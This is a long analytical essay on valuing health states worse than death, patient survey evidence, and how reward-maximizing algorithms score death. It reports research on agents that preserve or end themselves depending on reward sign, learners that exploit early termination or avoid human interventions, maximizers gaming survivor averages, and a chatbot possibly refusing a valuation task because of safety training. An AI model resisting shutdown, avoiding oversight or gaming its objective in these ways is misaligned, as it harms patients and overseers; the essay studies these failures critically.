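Valuation interviews are slow and can upset people. One respondent in Shah and colleagues' study found the subject distressing and withdrew. The designers of a welfare optimizer might therefore prefer to have a language model predict what people would say.

Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested this on treatment decisions using GPT-4 in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (2026). They built 50 synthetic patients from the survey responses of real people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient answered 48 questions, choosing between two treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. From 28 of the answers, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. In a further test, accuracy rose from 53% with 5 answers to 64%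 with 10, then levelled off.

GPT-4's 70% accuracy is too low for finding where someone ranks being dead, although Cheng and colleagues describe it as comparable to that of surrogates, the people who make decisions on a patient's behalf. The search that Shah and colleagues used takes up to five choices in a row. A model that is right 70% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only 17% of the time. GPT-4 did best on questions where the treatments differed most obviously, so it would probably struggle most with states near zero, where an error matters most to a maximizer. Today's models are far ahead of GPT-4 and may do better.

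Language models can also mispredict the views of a population. Khaokaew, Salim and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Bias in LLMs for Surveying Opinion and Decision Making*, gave four small open models demographic profiles and asked how likely each person was to accept a COVID-19 vaccine. They compared the answers with a large American survey from 2020. Early that year, about a quarter of people were unwilling to be vaccinated, and Llama 3 closely matched that share, but it underestimated the share when it rose above 40% in the summer. Most of the models understated the differences between racial groups, while Gemma 2 produced a rate about 16 times as high in one education group as in another.

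Vaccination is a much easier subject than illness and death, but the same errors would matter more in a value set. In the earlier example, seven of ten respondents valued a state at 0.3 and three at −1. A model that assigned everyone the most common answer would produce a value of 0.3. This would leave out the three people who found the state intolerable and understate the value of relieving it. If six of the ten had answered −1, the same model would produce −1 and leave out the four who wanted to live.

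A model trained to reproduce existing survey answers would also reproduce their faults. It would learn to answer −1 without learning how bad the state is, and it would pick up respondents' fears about money, family and poor care along with their views on health. Its designers would still have to decide whether to include the question about immediate death, which changed a fifth of the answers in the human experiment. Safety training could add another bias, because developers teach chatbots to respond with support when someone says they want to die. A model with that training might refuse the task or rate every state as better than dead. Its answers would then reflect the developer's rules for conversations with people in crisis rather than the public's views on illness.

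## How people living in these states judge their own lives

Most respondents in valuation surveys have to imagine severe illness, but people who live with it can say how their lives are going and whether they want to go on living. Those are separate questions, because someone can be unhappy and still want to live.

### Older people with negative scores

*People in states worse than dead* (Bernfort, Gerdle and colleagues, 2018) used a postal survey on chronic pain, sent to 10,000 people aged 65 and over in two Swedish municipalities. By the British table from the 1990s, 115 of the 6,611 people with usable answers were in a state worse than dead. Those 115 people had an average age of 81, and two thirds were women. The survey also asked them what they thought of their lives.

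| Question | Answers from people in states worse than dead |
|---|---|
| Life nowadays | About 45% happy or fairly happy, 55% not so happy |
| Life in general | 46% at least quite satisfactory |
| Personal life over the past four weeks | 43% not dissatisfied, 57% a little or very dissatisfied |
| Satisfaction with life, from 0 to 10 | About a third fairly to very satisfied, under 15% very dissatisfied |

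Bernfort and colleagues conclude that most of these people probably wouldn't judge their own state to be worse than dead. They may well be right, but the survey had no question about whether respondents would rather be dead. More than half of the group were unhappy, and we can't tell from the survey how many of the unhappy people still valued their lives.

The group is also small, and probably healthier than people in such states generally are. A third of the people contacted didn't reply, older people replied less often, and the most seriously ill are the least likely to fill in a long form.

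People in states above zero gave better answers to these questions on average. The British table therefore seems to separate better lives from worse ones, and Bernfort and colleagues suspect that its error lies in the overall level. Such an error matters mainly when valuing extra years of life, because it can make a gain count as a loss.

### Sweden's values from experience

Sweden's agency for reimbursing medicines prefers experience-based values, which come from people who are in the state themselves. *Swedish experience-based value sets for EQ-5D health states* (Burström, Sun and colleagues, 2013) estimates these values from postal surveys from 2004 and 2006. Respondents described their health on the EQ-5D-3L, then marked on a line from 0 to 10 how many years in full health would be as good as 10 years in their present state. About 45,000 people answered both parts. In the resulting table,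 the worst state has a value of 0.340, compared with −0.594 in the British table, and no state has a value below zero.

However, the survey used the ordinary trade-off task, which can't produce negative answers, so it in effect recorded any negative value as zero. Suppose seven of ten people in a state value it at 0.6 and the other three at −0.8. Their average is 0.18, but this task would give 0.42. The absence of negative values in the survey therefore adds little to Schneider's ethical case against using them.

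The figure of 0.340 is more informative because it is well above the lowest possible answer, but few people in very severe states contributed to it. Respondents reported only 148 of the 243 states. Just 50 people had severe problems with mobility, and 198 had severe problems with self-care. Most of the 3,287 people with any severe problem had only one.

Burström and colleagues therefore estimated how much each problem lowers the value and added up the reductions. They started at 0.969 for people who reported no problems, since these people may have problems the questionnaire doesn't cover. For severe problems on every item, they subtracted 0.125 for mobility, 0.028 for self-care, 0.136 for usual activities, 0.090 for pain and 0.208 for anxiety or depression. They subtracted another 0.043 for having any severe problem, which leaves 0.34. Moderate and severe self-care problems both subtract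 0.028, because respondents with severe problems didn't give lower values and the researchers merged the two levels. A severe self-care problem therefore lowers the value more than a moderate one only when no other item is severe, because it then adds the 0.043 reduction.

The people missing from the surveys were probably worse off. Neither survey included anyone over 80, and about 40% of those who received a questionnaire didn't return it. Another 3,692 respondents skipped the trade-off question, and they were older and in worse health than those who answered it.

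The gap between the tables also appears within Sweden, so differences between Britain and Sweden can't account for all of it. In *Experience-Based Swedish TTO and VAS Value Sets*, Burström, Teni and colleagues (2020) repeated the exercise with the five-level questionnaire, using trade-off answers from 13,381 people. *Estimating a social value set for EQ-5D-5L in Sweden* (Sun, Chuang and colleagues, 2022) used the composite task to collect values for imagined states from 775 members of the Swedish public. The worst state has a value of 0.244 in the experience-based table and −0.314 in the public's. The composite task accepts answers down to −1, so part of this gap may come from the method. For mild states, however, people in the state give lower values than people imagining it.

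A welfare optimizer that adopted experience-based values would count years in more health states as a gain, but it would assign less benefit to relief. Moving someone from the worst EQ-5D-3L state to the best for a year gains 1.594 QALYs on the British table and only 0.63 on the Swedish one. The optimizer would also prioritize illnesses differently, because anxiety and depression lower the experience-based values most, whereas the Swedish public gave the most weight to pain.

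### Why patients and the public disagree

One explanation, which Rubin and Schneider share, is that people imagining an illness focus on what they would lose and overlook how they would adapt. On this account, patients know more, and their values are the better guide.

Patients may also lower their standards. Psychologists call changes in how ill people judge their lives "response shift". *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) describes three kinds. A keen runner who can no longer walk might still rate her life at 7 out of 10, as she did before. She may now be comparing an ordinary day with her worst weeks in hospital, so that a 7 describes a worse life than it used to (recalibration). She may care less about sport and more about her family (reprioritization). Or she may have changed her mind about what a good life is (reconceptualization).

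Only recalibration makes her answer misleading as a measure of change. In the other two cases, her life is going better by her current standards, and a system meant to serve her has no obvious reason to use her old ones instead. Time trade-off is less vulnerable to recalibration because people answer in years of full health instead of points on a scale, though after a long illness they may not clearly remember what full health was like.

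Patients may also value health states differently from the public because their preferences differ, even if they know no more. In *Do they just know more, or do they also have different preferences?*, Elliott and Tsuchiya (2022) looked for a way to separate the effects of knowledge and preferences. People with severe depression should know more than others about depression, but they have no special knowledge of pain. If they also value pain differently, better information can't be the whole reason.

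Elliott and Tsuchiya reanalysed an online survey in which British adults under 66 chose between lives of different length and health. The 59 people with severe or extreme anxiety or depression valued a year with pain 0.26 to 0.39 lower than similar people without such problems did, depending on the level of pain. The two groups' values for anxiety and depression didn't differ significantly. Elliott and Tsuchiya infer that the groups have different opinions, and that anyone who relies on patients' values must therefore justify giving some people's preferences more weight than others'.

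Elliott and Tsuchiya call the evidence exploratory because the groups were small and allowing for respondents' own health didn't improve the statistical model overall. Another possible reading is that people with depression may know something others don't about how hard pain is to bear when one is already depressed, which would count as better information.

The same data also qualify the Swedish result. People with serious pain valued the worst state at −0.54, compared with −0.85 for similar people without it. For serious anxiety or depression, the figures were −0.69 and −0.84. Experience of illness seems to have raised the values, but not to near zero, and the estimates are imprecise. These respondents were still imagining the worst state, which is usually much worse than their own.

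### People with locked-in syndrome

People with locked-in syndrome are fully conscious but almost completely paralysed and unable to speak. Most can communicate only by moving their eyes, blinking, or using a computer that follows their gaze. The usual cause is a stroke, though the nerve disease ALS can lead to a similar state. Healthy people tend to dread it. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* cites a study by Gipson and colleagues in which 35.8% of healthy people said they would want treatment withdrawn if they were locked in, and 38.9% were unsure.

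*A survey on self-assessed well-being* (Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues, 2011) describes a "happy majority, miserable minority" among people with chronic locked-in syndrome. The researchers approached 168 members of a French patients' association. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* summarizes the answers of 65 people, of whom 72% were happy and 82% were satisfied with their personal relationships, but 40% were dissatisfied with their social participation. Euthanasia was the wish of 7%, and 58% would not want resuscitation if their heart stopped.

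If the percentages refer to the same people, at least 30% were happy and would still decline resuscitation. Declining it is therefore poor evidence that someone considers their present life worse than being dead. People who decline may accept dying at some point without wanting to die now, or may fear the condition they would be left in.

These surveys don't directly test negative values, since none reports EQ-5D scores. A locked-in person with no pain or anxiety might be in state 55511, which many national tables rate above zero. But among the French locked-in people that Rousseau and colleagues studied, 44% had chronic pain and 55% had anxiety or a mood disorder.

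Early deaths also affect who can be surveyed. Rousseau and colleagues cite figures showing that when the cause is a stroke or another problem with the blood supply, 87% of patients die within the first four months, although early rehabilitation and better nursing reduce the risk. Their own respondents had typically been locked in for seven or eight years. A happy majority among long-term survivors is weak evidence about the first weeks, when doctors and families face many of the hardest decisions. We also don't know whether the patients who died would have adapted as well.

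Early deaths can't explain how the survivors' ratings changed later. Rousseau and colleagues asked their group the same questions in 2007 and 2013. Of the 30 people who rated their quality of life both times, 11 reported an improvement, 10 no change and 9 a decline. Only two of the original 67 had died, but another 26 didn't return the second questionnaire. The 11 people whose physical condition had worsened didn't rate their lives significantly lower than the others, but they were too few to rule out a real difference.

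Families can misjudge how a locked-in person feels. *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life* (Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues, 2019) found that carers overestimated depression among 19 patients with ALS in Poland. *Quality of life and mental health in the locked-in-state* (Aust, Linse and colleagues, 2022) compared the scores of 15 German patients, on a scale from 0 to 10, with their partners' guesses. Six partners guessed too low and five too high. The patients whose partners guessed too high had a median score of 3, so a system that relied on relatives could miss some of the people who most needed help.

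### Whether wishes last

Rousseau and colleagues also recorded people's wishes about resuscitation and euthanasia. Of 23 people who wanted resuscitation in 2007, 15 still wanted it in 2013. A system that had stored the first answer would have been wrong about the other eight. The one person in the follow-up who had wished for euthanasia in 2007 no longer did. We can't estimate from a single case how often such wishes pass, but it shows that they can, so a system shouldn't treat one as permanent.

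Most of the Polish patients hadn't originally wanted a ventilator connected through the windpipe, and 12 of the 17 who used one had started in an emergency, but all 17 would choose it again. Polish law gives patients no way to stop this treatment once it has begun, so some may have come to terms with a decision they couldn't reverse. Still, only 2 of the 19 patients had a clinically significant wish for an earlier death.

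Depression makes a single answer even less reliable. In the French follow-up, people with suicidal thoughts rated their quality of life at 0.5 on average, on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with 2.0 for the others. Over the six years, 31% of the group developed anxiety or a mood disorder. Elliott and Tsuchiya's respondents with serious anxiety or depression also judged pain to be worse. They answered only once, so the study can't show whether their values would rise as they recovered. But depression is treatable, and a wish to die may ease as it lifts. A system that receives such an answer should treat it as a reason to get the person help.

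The consent rule requires a stable wish, but these studies don't show how long a wish must last to be stable. Two questionnaires six years apart can't show whether the wish changed in between. A patient who agrees to continue treatment can also change their mind next week, but death is irreversible. Designers therefore have good reason to require much more confirmation before a system acts on a wish for less life than before it acts on a wish for more.

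### Life satisfaction and its own zero

A designer might use life satisfaction instead of health values. People rate their lives as a whole, usually from 0 to 10, so their answers can reflect family, work and faith as well as health. To add up these ratings over time, the designer must decide which rating is equivalent to being dead, called the neutral point. The value of a year is then (*s* − *n*)/(10 − *n*), where *s* is the person's rating and *n* is the neutral point, so a rating of 10 has a value of 1 and a rating at the neutral point has a value of 0.

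The labels on the scales don't show where that point is, because neither defines 0 in relation to being dead. In the Swedish survey of older people, 0 meant "very dissatisfied", and on the German scale it meant the worst possible quality of life.

The Polish study gives two very different indications of where the neutral point lies. Its patients rated their lives from −5, for the worst period they had ever known, to 5, for the best. Kuzma-Kozakiewicz and colleagues count scores of 0 and above as a positive quality of life, which would put the neutral point at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Eight of the 19 patients scored below 0, yet all eight would again choose the treatment that was keeping them alive. A quarter of the patients scored −2 or less, equivalent to 3 or less out of 10, and at least three of these had no clinically significant wish for an earlier death. For those patients, the neutral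 point was probably below 3. It may also vary from person to person, since some people's worst period was much worse than others'.

For someone who scores 2 out of 10, the choice determines whether a longer life counts as a gain.

| Neutral point | Value of a year at 2 out of 10 | Total for ten more years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.14 | −1.4 |
| 5 | −0.60 | −6.0 |

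If the true neutral point is 2, ten years rated 2 should count as neutral. Setting the point at 1 would count them as a gain of 1.1, and setting it at 3 would count them as a loss of 1.4. A maximizer would act on that difference even though neither the person's life nor their rating of it had changed.

The rating also depends on the question. Aust and colleagues used two measures with the same patients. The median was 4 out of 10 when patients gave a single overall rating, and 66 out of 100 when they chose the five areas of life that mattered most to them and rated their satisfaction with each. Many chose family or their partner and were highly satisfied with them. If 5 out of 10, or 50 out of 100, is treated as neutral, the first median is below neutral and the second is well above it.

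Burström and colleagues faced the same problem with health ratings. Their respondents did the trade-off and also rated their own health from 0 to 100, and the estimate for the worst state was 17. The state's value is 0.08 if being dead belongs at 10 on that scale, and −0.03 if it belongs at 20. The researchers didn't know where to put being dead, so they decided not to convert the ratings into values. A designer could ask each person for their own neutral point, but that would mean asking people who are ill or depressed to compare their lives with being dead. The designer would also be relying on an answer that may change.

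## What a maximizing system does when life scores below death

Every welfare measure described so far can score some lives below zero, by mistake or by design. A maximizer compares those scores with the score for being dead, which often nobody has deliberately chosen. In those cases, death scores 0 because a dead person adds nothing more to the total, or because the software stops counting when a case ends.

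### An ideal agent and its own end

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. After each action, the program receives an observation and a number called a reward. It learns to choose actions with a high expected total of future rewards. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) worked out what happens when the program might stop running. They studied AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a general learner that no real computer could run, and a simpler agent that already knows how its world works.

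Martin and colleagues define an agent's death as the point after which it receives no more observations and takes no more actions. If an agent's model of the world gives its possible next observations probabilities that add up to only 0.9, the missing 0.1 is the chance that it dies. The agent calculates its expected total reward by weighting each possible reward by its probability, so the missing 0.1 adds nothing. The total is the same as if the agent had a 0.1 chance of entering a permanent state with a reward of 0, and Martin and colleagues prove that this holds for every way of choosing actions. The agent therefore behaves as if death had a reward of 0, although nobody set that value.

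Two further theorems concern the agent that knows its world. If no reward is negative and some available action has a positive total, the agent avoids any action that is certain to end it at once, because ending gives a total of 0, the lowest possible. If every reward is negative, the agent takes an action that is certain to end it at once whenever one is available, because 0 is then the highest possible total. Neither theorem covers a mix of positive and negative rewards, but the agent still compares its expected future total with 0. For example, two steps at −0.4 followed by ten at 0.5 add up to 4.2, so it would continue.

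Adding the same constant to every reward can reverse the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent can either run for ten more steps at a reward of 0.3 each or end now.

| Scoring | Ten more steps | End now |
|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 3 | 0 |
| 1 subtracted from every reward | −7 | 0 |
| 1 subtracted from every reward and from each step after the end | −7 | −10 |

Adding a constant to the reward at each step, or subtracting one, normally doesn't change how the options rank, because they all last equally long and their totals shift by the same amount. But when a constant is subtracted, an option that ends early loses less than the others, so it can move up the ranking. The original ranking is restored only if the designer gives the missing steps a score and shifts it by the same constant. Multiplying every reward by a positive number doesn't cause this problem, because missing steps that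 count as 0 still count as 0.

Martin and colleagues conclude that the range of rewards determines how strongly a reward-maximizing agent preserves itself. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent capable enough to be dangerous would shut itself down, but they admit that such an agent would also be a risk. They warn that programs people can build may behave differently from the idealized agents they analyze.

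### From the agent's end to a patient's

The theorems are about the agent's own end, but the same arithmetic applies to patients because a QALY total also counts nothing after death. Just as the agent's end removes all future terms from the sum, a patient's death removes that patient's future terms, which raises the total if they would have added up to less than zero.

The research model for lung cancer screening in *Robust POMDP Framework for Lung Cancer Screening Problems* (2026) scores patients by quality-adjusted survival. It adds a full year for a patient who survives the year and an average of half a year for one who dies during it. It subtracts an amount for the burden of a screening result. The death state has a final reward of zero, on the grounds that a dead person has no expected survival time.

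Martin and colleagues show that AIXI's estimate of the risk of death on the path it takes falls towards zero, whatever the true risk, because it can observe its survival but never its death. A medical system, by contrast, can learn from patients' deaths, unless its records include only survivors. But it also keeps running after a patient dies, so it can repeat the same mistake with the next patient.

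### Programs that finish early

Programmers have seen the same effect in simulations. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard toolkit for reinforcement learning, separates two ways for a training run to stop. In termination, the task has ended, usually in success or failure, and the program counts all later rewards as 0. In truncation, an arbitrary cutoff such as a time limit stops the run early, and the program uses an estimate of the rewards the run would still have earned.

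Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found that assigning zero reward after termination distorted a common way of teaching programs to imitate experts. In this method, a second program, the discriminator, estimates the probability *D* that an action came from the expert. The learner's reward is either −log(1 − *D*), which is always positive, or log *D*, which is always negative. Learners with positive rewards went round in circles to collect more instead of finishing the task. When rewards were negative, learners had a reason to stop as soon as possible, because zero was better than any reward they could get by continuing.

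Kostrikov and colleagues tested the effect of the reward's sign alone by fixing the discriminator at 0.5 for every action, so that it gave the learner no information about the expert. They used the positive formula on a simulated hopping robot whose run ends if it falls. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's score, because it earned another 0.69 for every step it stayed upright.

A formula that allows both positive and negative rewards doesn't solve the problem by itself. Early in training, the discriminator easily told the learner from the expert, so most rewards were negative and learners often finished early instead of practising. The fix was to give the end state its own score, learned from the expert's examples. A simulated robot arm trained this way learned quickly from human demonstrations, but it failed completely after 600 demonstrations when trained with the positive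 formula and no end-state score.

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) turned the problem into a quick test for other programmers. The learner can move back and forth between two positions until time runs out, or step into a third position that ends the run. Every step earns +1 in EarlyTerm+, where the learner should keep going, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, where it should stop. Three programs implemented the same imitation method. Two matched the expert when they should keep going but did worse than random choice when they should stop. The third succeeded when it should stop and failed when it should keep going. Since the method was the same, the difference came from details of the code that a user might never examine.

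When a run can end well or badly, a system needs to learn a separate score for each kind of ending. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) used a task in which opening any of four doors ended the run but only the red door counted as success. They argue that a learner may get so much of its reward from reaching the end that it can't distinguish the right door from the wrong ones. Learners with the 2018 repair settled on poor solutions in such tasks. A hospital stay can likewise end in discharge or death, so a treatment system needs to score the two separately.

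Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, measured how large the effect can be by training programs to balance a simulated double pendulum. A constant added to the rewards made them always positive or always negative. The table gives average scores over 12 training runs for one of the two learning methods tested.

| Value assumed after the run ends | Positive rewards | Negative rewards |
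|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8,662 | 35.5 |
| The program's own estimate | 9,357 | 6,443 |
| Deliberately low | 9,358 | 8,132 |

When rewards were negative and the value after the end was zero, dropping the pendulum was the quickest way to stop losing points. Kobayashi therefore recommends a low value after the end whether rewards are positive or negative. *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) recommends a low value when rewards are positive but a high one when they are negative, so that the program finishes quickly. That advice suits a maze, where each step loses a point and the end is the goal. It would be disastrous for patients in states worse than dead, because the program would hasten their deaths. Rewards are negative in both cases, so a program can't use their sign to determine whether reaching the end is a success.

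In newer work, the way a run ends still causes problems. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a run ended whenever an expert stepped in to stop the program. Even with the added reward set to zero throughout, the program learned to avoid interventions at the expense of its task, and its success rate collapsed. Treating the intervention as a truncation fixed this. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) found that when failure ended a run, programs that learn to reach goals overestimated their prospects because they ignored the chance of not surviving to the goal. Accounting for that chance improved both survival and performance.

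### How treatment-learning systems score death

Researchers also apply reinforcement learning to medical records to find treatment policies that might do better than doctors' past decisions. In *Reward the Reward Designer*, Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup point out that health care, unlike a game, has no natural score, so somebody has to invent one. In *medR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) add that there are no guidelines for doing so.

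The usual test case is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system chooses doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) describes equal and opposite rewards for survival and death as a widely used baseline. Xu and colleagues use +100 and −100 for their baseline. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* uses the same values for people in hospital with breathing difficulty. In *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to recommend sepsis treatment, with rewards of +15 for survival and −15 for death.

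Other studies score death at 0. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) assigns 100 for survival and 0 otherwise. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) assigns 1 for survival and 0 for death, so the expected total equals the probability of surviving. In its simulation, that probability is 0.78 if the system picks treatments at random and 0.88 under the best policy. The simulation is intended only for comparing algorithms, not for guiding care.

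If only survival and death are scored, it hardly matters whether death scores 0 or −100. Suppose survival scores 100 and a patient's chance of survival is *p*. The expected total is 100*p* if death scores 0 and 200*p* − 100 if death scores −100, and both are highest when *p* is highest. The schemes differ slightly if later rewards count for less, because the negative score then also favours postponing a death.

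The value assigned to death matters much more when the system also scores the patient's condition during treatment. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its sepsis reward on a running measure of organ failure, which it describes as more suitable than a score based only on the final outcome. Suppose a similar system deducts 10 points for each step with organ failure and adds 100 for survival. A patient who recovers after 12 such steps scores −20. A patient who dies after one scores −10 if death counts as 0, and −110 if it counts as −100. With death at 0, the system would rank the early death above the recovery.

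Xu and colleagues leave death out of their reward. They had a language model write code that scores how close a patient's readings are to normal. The reward is the change in that score minus a penalty for aggressive treatment, so death affects the total only through the worsening readings that usually come before it. They chose this design because survival is a noisy measure of the quality of care, since a sturdy patient may survive poor treatment and a very ill one may die despite the best. They still check whether high scores go with low mortality, an important safeguard when the reward omits death.

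Systems that count only costs have the greatest need for an explicit cost for death, because every visit adds to the total. *Medical follow-up optimization* (2024) adds up the costs of visits, the course of the disease and the effects of treatment on quality of life, and includes a separate cost for dying. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) does the same in an example that follows a patient over 50 visits. The size of the cost for death matters because, if each visit added 2 points and death added fewer than 100, the total would be lower if the patient died at the start than if they attended all 50 visits.

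A few research systems maximize QALYs directly. *From mechanistic models to artificial intelligence* describes one that adjusts cancer drug doses for older patients. *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another that learns treatment policies for people at risk of heart attacks and strokes. Its reward for each year is the quality-of-life weight for the patient's condition minus the burden of the medication, and rewards stop accumulating only at death. Weights for these conditions are normally well above zero, so keeping patients alive raises the total. If a designer reused the same code for illnesses with negative values, it would reward earlier death instead.

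### A small error near zero

Even if death really belongs at 0, a maximizer can wrongly place a life below it, because it works from estimates of how good a life is. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a true value of 0.05, so further life is a small gain on the measure, and the estimates follow a bell curve around that value with a standard deviation of 0.2. Zero is a quarter of a standard deviation below the true value, so about 40% of the estimates are negative, and a system that relied on these estimates would count further life as a loss for about 400 of the patients.

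The system counts wrongly stopping treatment as a small loss. A patient who loses ten years scored at 0.05 loses only 0.5 QALYs, equal to half a year of healthy life, and the calculation gives no extra weight to the fact that the mistake can't be undone. If a single negative estimate is enough to stop treatment, checking more often makes the mistake more likely. With six independent estimates, the chance that at least one is negative is about 95%.

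A designer can reduce the error by using the system's data on similar patients. If their values average 0.4, also with a standard deviation of 0.2, the best guess for someone with an estimate of −0.05 is halfway between the two, at 0.175. The chance that this person's true value is below zero is then only about 11%. But this corrects only random error. If the value set puts zero in the wrong place, the average for similar patients is wrong too, and repeating the measurement won't correct it.

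A maximizer that plans ahead also has a reason to wait. Suppose each year in a patient's health state is equally likely to be worth 0.3 or −0.4, and the true value is the same every year. Ten years have an expected total of −0.5, so death at 0 scores higher. But if the system will learn the true value after one year, it can continue for that year at an expected loss of 0.05, then have an even chance of nine more years at 0.3. The expected total is 1.3, so it waits. This protects the patient only while the system has more to learn. If the value turns out to be −0.4, the system counts the other nine years as a loss, whatever the patient wants.

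### Suffering below the floor

With a floor of −1, a maximizer records both −5 and −1.5 as −1. A treatment that moves someone from −5 to −1.5 brings enormous relief but adds nothing to the total, just as improvements that stay below zero add nothing under a zero floor. The system would also accept a policy that moved one person from −1.5 to −5 and another from 0.80 to 0.81, because the recorded total would rise by 0.01.

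Limits of this kind are common in machine learning because extreme rewards make training unstable. Wu and colleagues multiply their totals by 0.1 and cap the results at −2 and 2, so totals of −20 and −50 both become −2. This may do no harm in a system that chooses drug doses over a few days, but in a general welfare measure it would hide the differences among the people who most need help.

Lowering the floor restores those differences, but a short period of extreme suffering can then outweigh many good years. Two years at −5 followed by ten at 0.6 total 4 with a floor of −1, but −4 with no floor. If a maximizer with no floor could not relieve the two bad years, it would rank immediate death above all twelve years, even though the person might greatly value the last ten.

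### Averages that rise when someone dies

A designer may prefer an average to a total, since averages are easier to compare between populations of different sizes. Suppose three people have values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, for an average of 0.7. If the third person dies and the system averages only over the living, the average rises to 0.85, even though all three lives were rated better than death.

Averaging over only the living in effect scores death at the current average instead of at 0, so the death of anyone below the average raises it. In this example, the average is now 0.85, so the death of the person at 0.8 would raise it to 0.9 and leave only the best-off person. A floor of zero would not prevent this, since all the values were already above zero.

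The fix is to average over everyone who was alive when the decision was made, counting those who die as 0. The average then falls from 0.7 to about 0.57 when the third person dies. Hospitals that report the average quality of life of surviving patients should watch for the same problem, because their figures can improve when their sickest patients die. An official may notice this, but a maximizer rewarded for the survivors' average would exploit it to raise its score.

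### Lives that have not begun

A broad welfare optimizer could also affect how many people are born, for example through its advice on fertility treatment or support for parents. A person who never exists adds 0 to a summed measure. The system therefore counts a new life as a gain if its predicted total is positive and as a loss if it is negative.

Many people think it would be wrong to have a child whose life was certain to contain nothing but suffering, but a negative value on a health measure doesn't establish that. A system that expected a child to live 50 years in a state valued at −0.1 would count the life as a loss of 5 QALYs, although many people whose health states have negative values are satisfied with their lives. The system can't ask a child who doesn't exist yet, so a consent rule gives no guidance. If it prevented the birth, it could never find out that its prediction was wrong.

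The same sum applies to a whole population. Suppose 90 people have a value of 0.2 and ten have a value of −2. The total is 18 − 20 = −2, which is lower than the 0 of an empty world. With a floor of −1 the total is 8, and with a floor of zero it is 18. Whether the population scores higher than an empty world therefore depends on a technical choice about how to score the ten worst lives. Without a floor, raising those ten people to 0 would add 20 to the total, while ending the population would add only 2. But if the system could not relieve them, ending all 100 lives would still score higher than leaving everyone as they are, even though 90 of those lives are good for the people living them.

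The philosopher R. N. Smart made a related objection in 1958, in a short reply to Karl Popper, who had suggested that public policy should aim to reduce suffering instead of increasing happiness. Smart replied that if this were the only aim, a ruler who could end the human race painlessly would have a duty to do so. Popper's defenders can answer that he proposed it alongside other aims, such as tolerance and resistance to tyranny. A summed measure also differs from the aim Smart criticized because it counts good years too. But Smart's objection still applies to a maximizer whenever the total is negative, because it has no other aims to restrain it unless its designers add them.

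Simon Knutsson, in *The World Destruction Argument*, replies that ordinary utilitarianism has a similar problem even when the total is positive. Replacing everybody with happier beings would raise the total, so a utilitarian who objects to Smart's ruler should be uneasy about replacement too. This is a fair point about the theories, but it gives someone designing a maximizer another case to worry about in which the sum favours ending a population.

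John Broome's *Weighing Lives* (2004) suggests that such sums may use the wrong zero. The health scale's zero is at best an estimate of the neutral level for a year of life, at which living longer is neither better nor worse for the person. To value a population, Broome would use the neutral level for a whole life, at which adding a new person makes the world neither better nor worse. He would subtract that level from each person's lifetime welfare and add up the results. If that level were 20 QALYs, a new life of 50 would count as 30 and one of 15 as −5, even if all of its years were good.

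An analyst must subtract this amount once for each person, not once for each year. For someone already alive, the deduction is 20 whether they die at 40 or at 80, so it can't affect decisions about their treatment. If a programmer spread it over the years, each extra year would be worth less and many could become losses, as in the reinforcement-learning examples.

Many people think that having a child is neutral over a wide range of good lives. Broome argues against this with three options: no child, a child with a lifetime wellbeing of 30, or the same child with 50. If having no child is exactly as good as each of the others, those two must be equally good, yet 50 is plainly better for the child. Defenders of the view reply that having a child may be neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as having none. They may be right, but a maximizer that gives each option a single number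 can't represent this.

Peter Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) builds on ethicists' proofs that no ranking of populations can satisfy certain short lists of conditions that each seem hard to reject. Broome's neutral level illustrates the difficulty. If it is 0, a million lives with a lifetime total of 0.1 QALYs each outrank a thousand lives of 60 each, by 100,000 to 60,000. Raising the level to 20 avoids that result, but then adding ten good lives of 15 each counts as −50, which is worse than the −30 for adding one life of suffering with a total of −10.

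Eckersley concluded that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives, including medical decisions, should use an incomplete ranking, or several rankings each with a probability of being correct, instead of a single precise objective. The theorems are about populations of different sizes, so they support this advice for a system that can affect who will exist. They give much less reason to avoid a precise objective in a system choosing between treatments for a fixed group of patients.

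Another reply is that an uncertain system must still do something, and doing nothing can also end a life. But if the system averages the rankings by their probabilities, it has a single objective again. Suppose a population scores −4 under one ranking, which has a probability of 0.6, and 3 under another, which has a probability of 0.4. The average is −1.2, so the system would prefer an empty world, which scores 0, even though the rankings disagree about whether the population's existence is good. For the uncertainty to offer any protection, the designers would have to make the system treat that disagreement as a reason to leave the decision to people.
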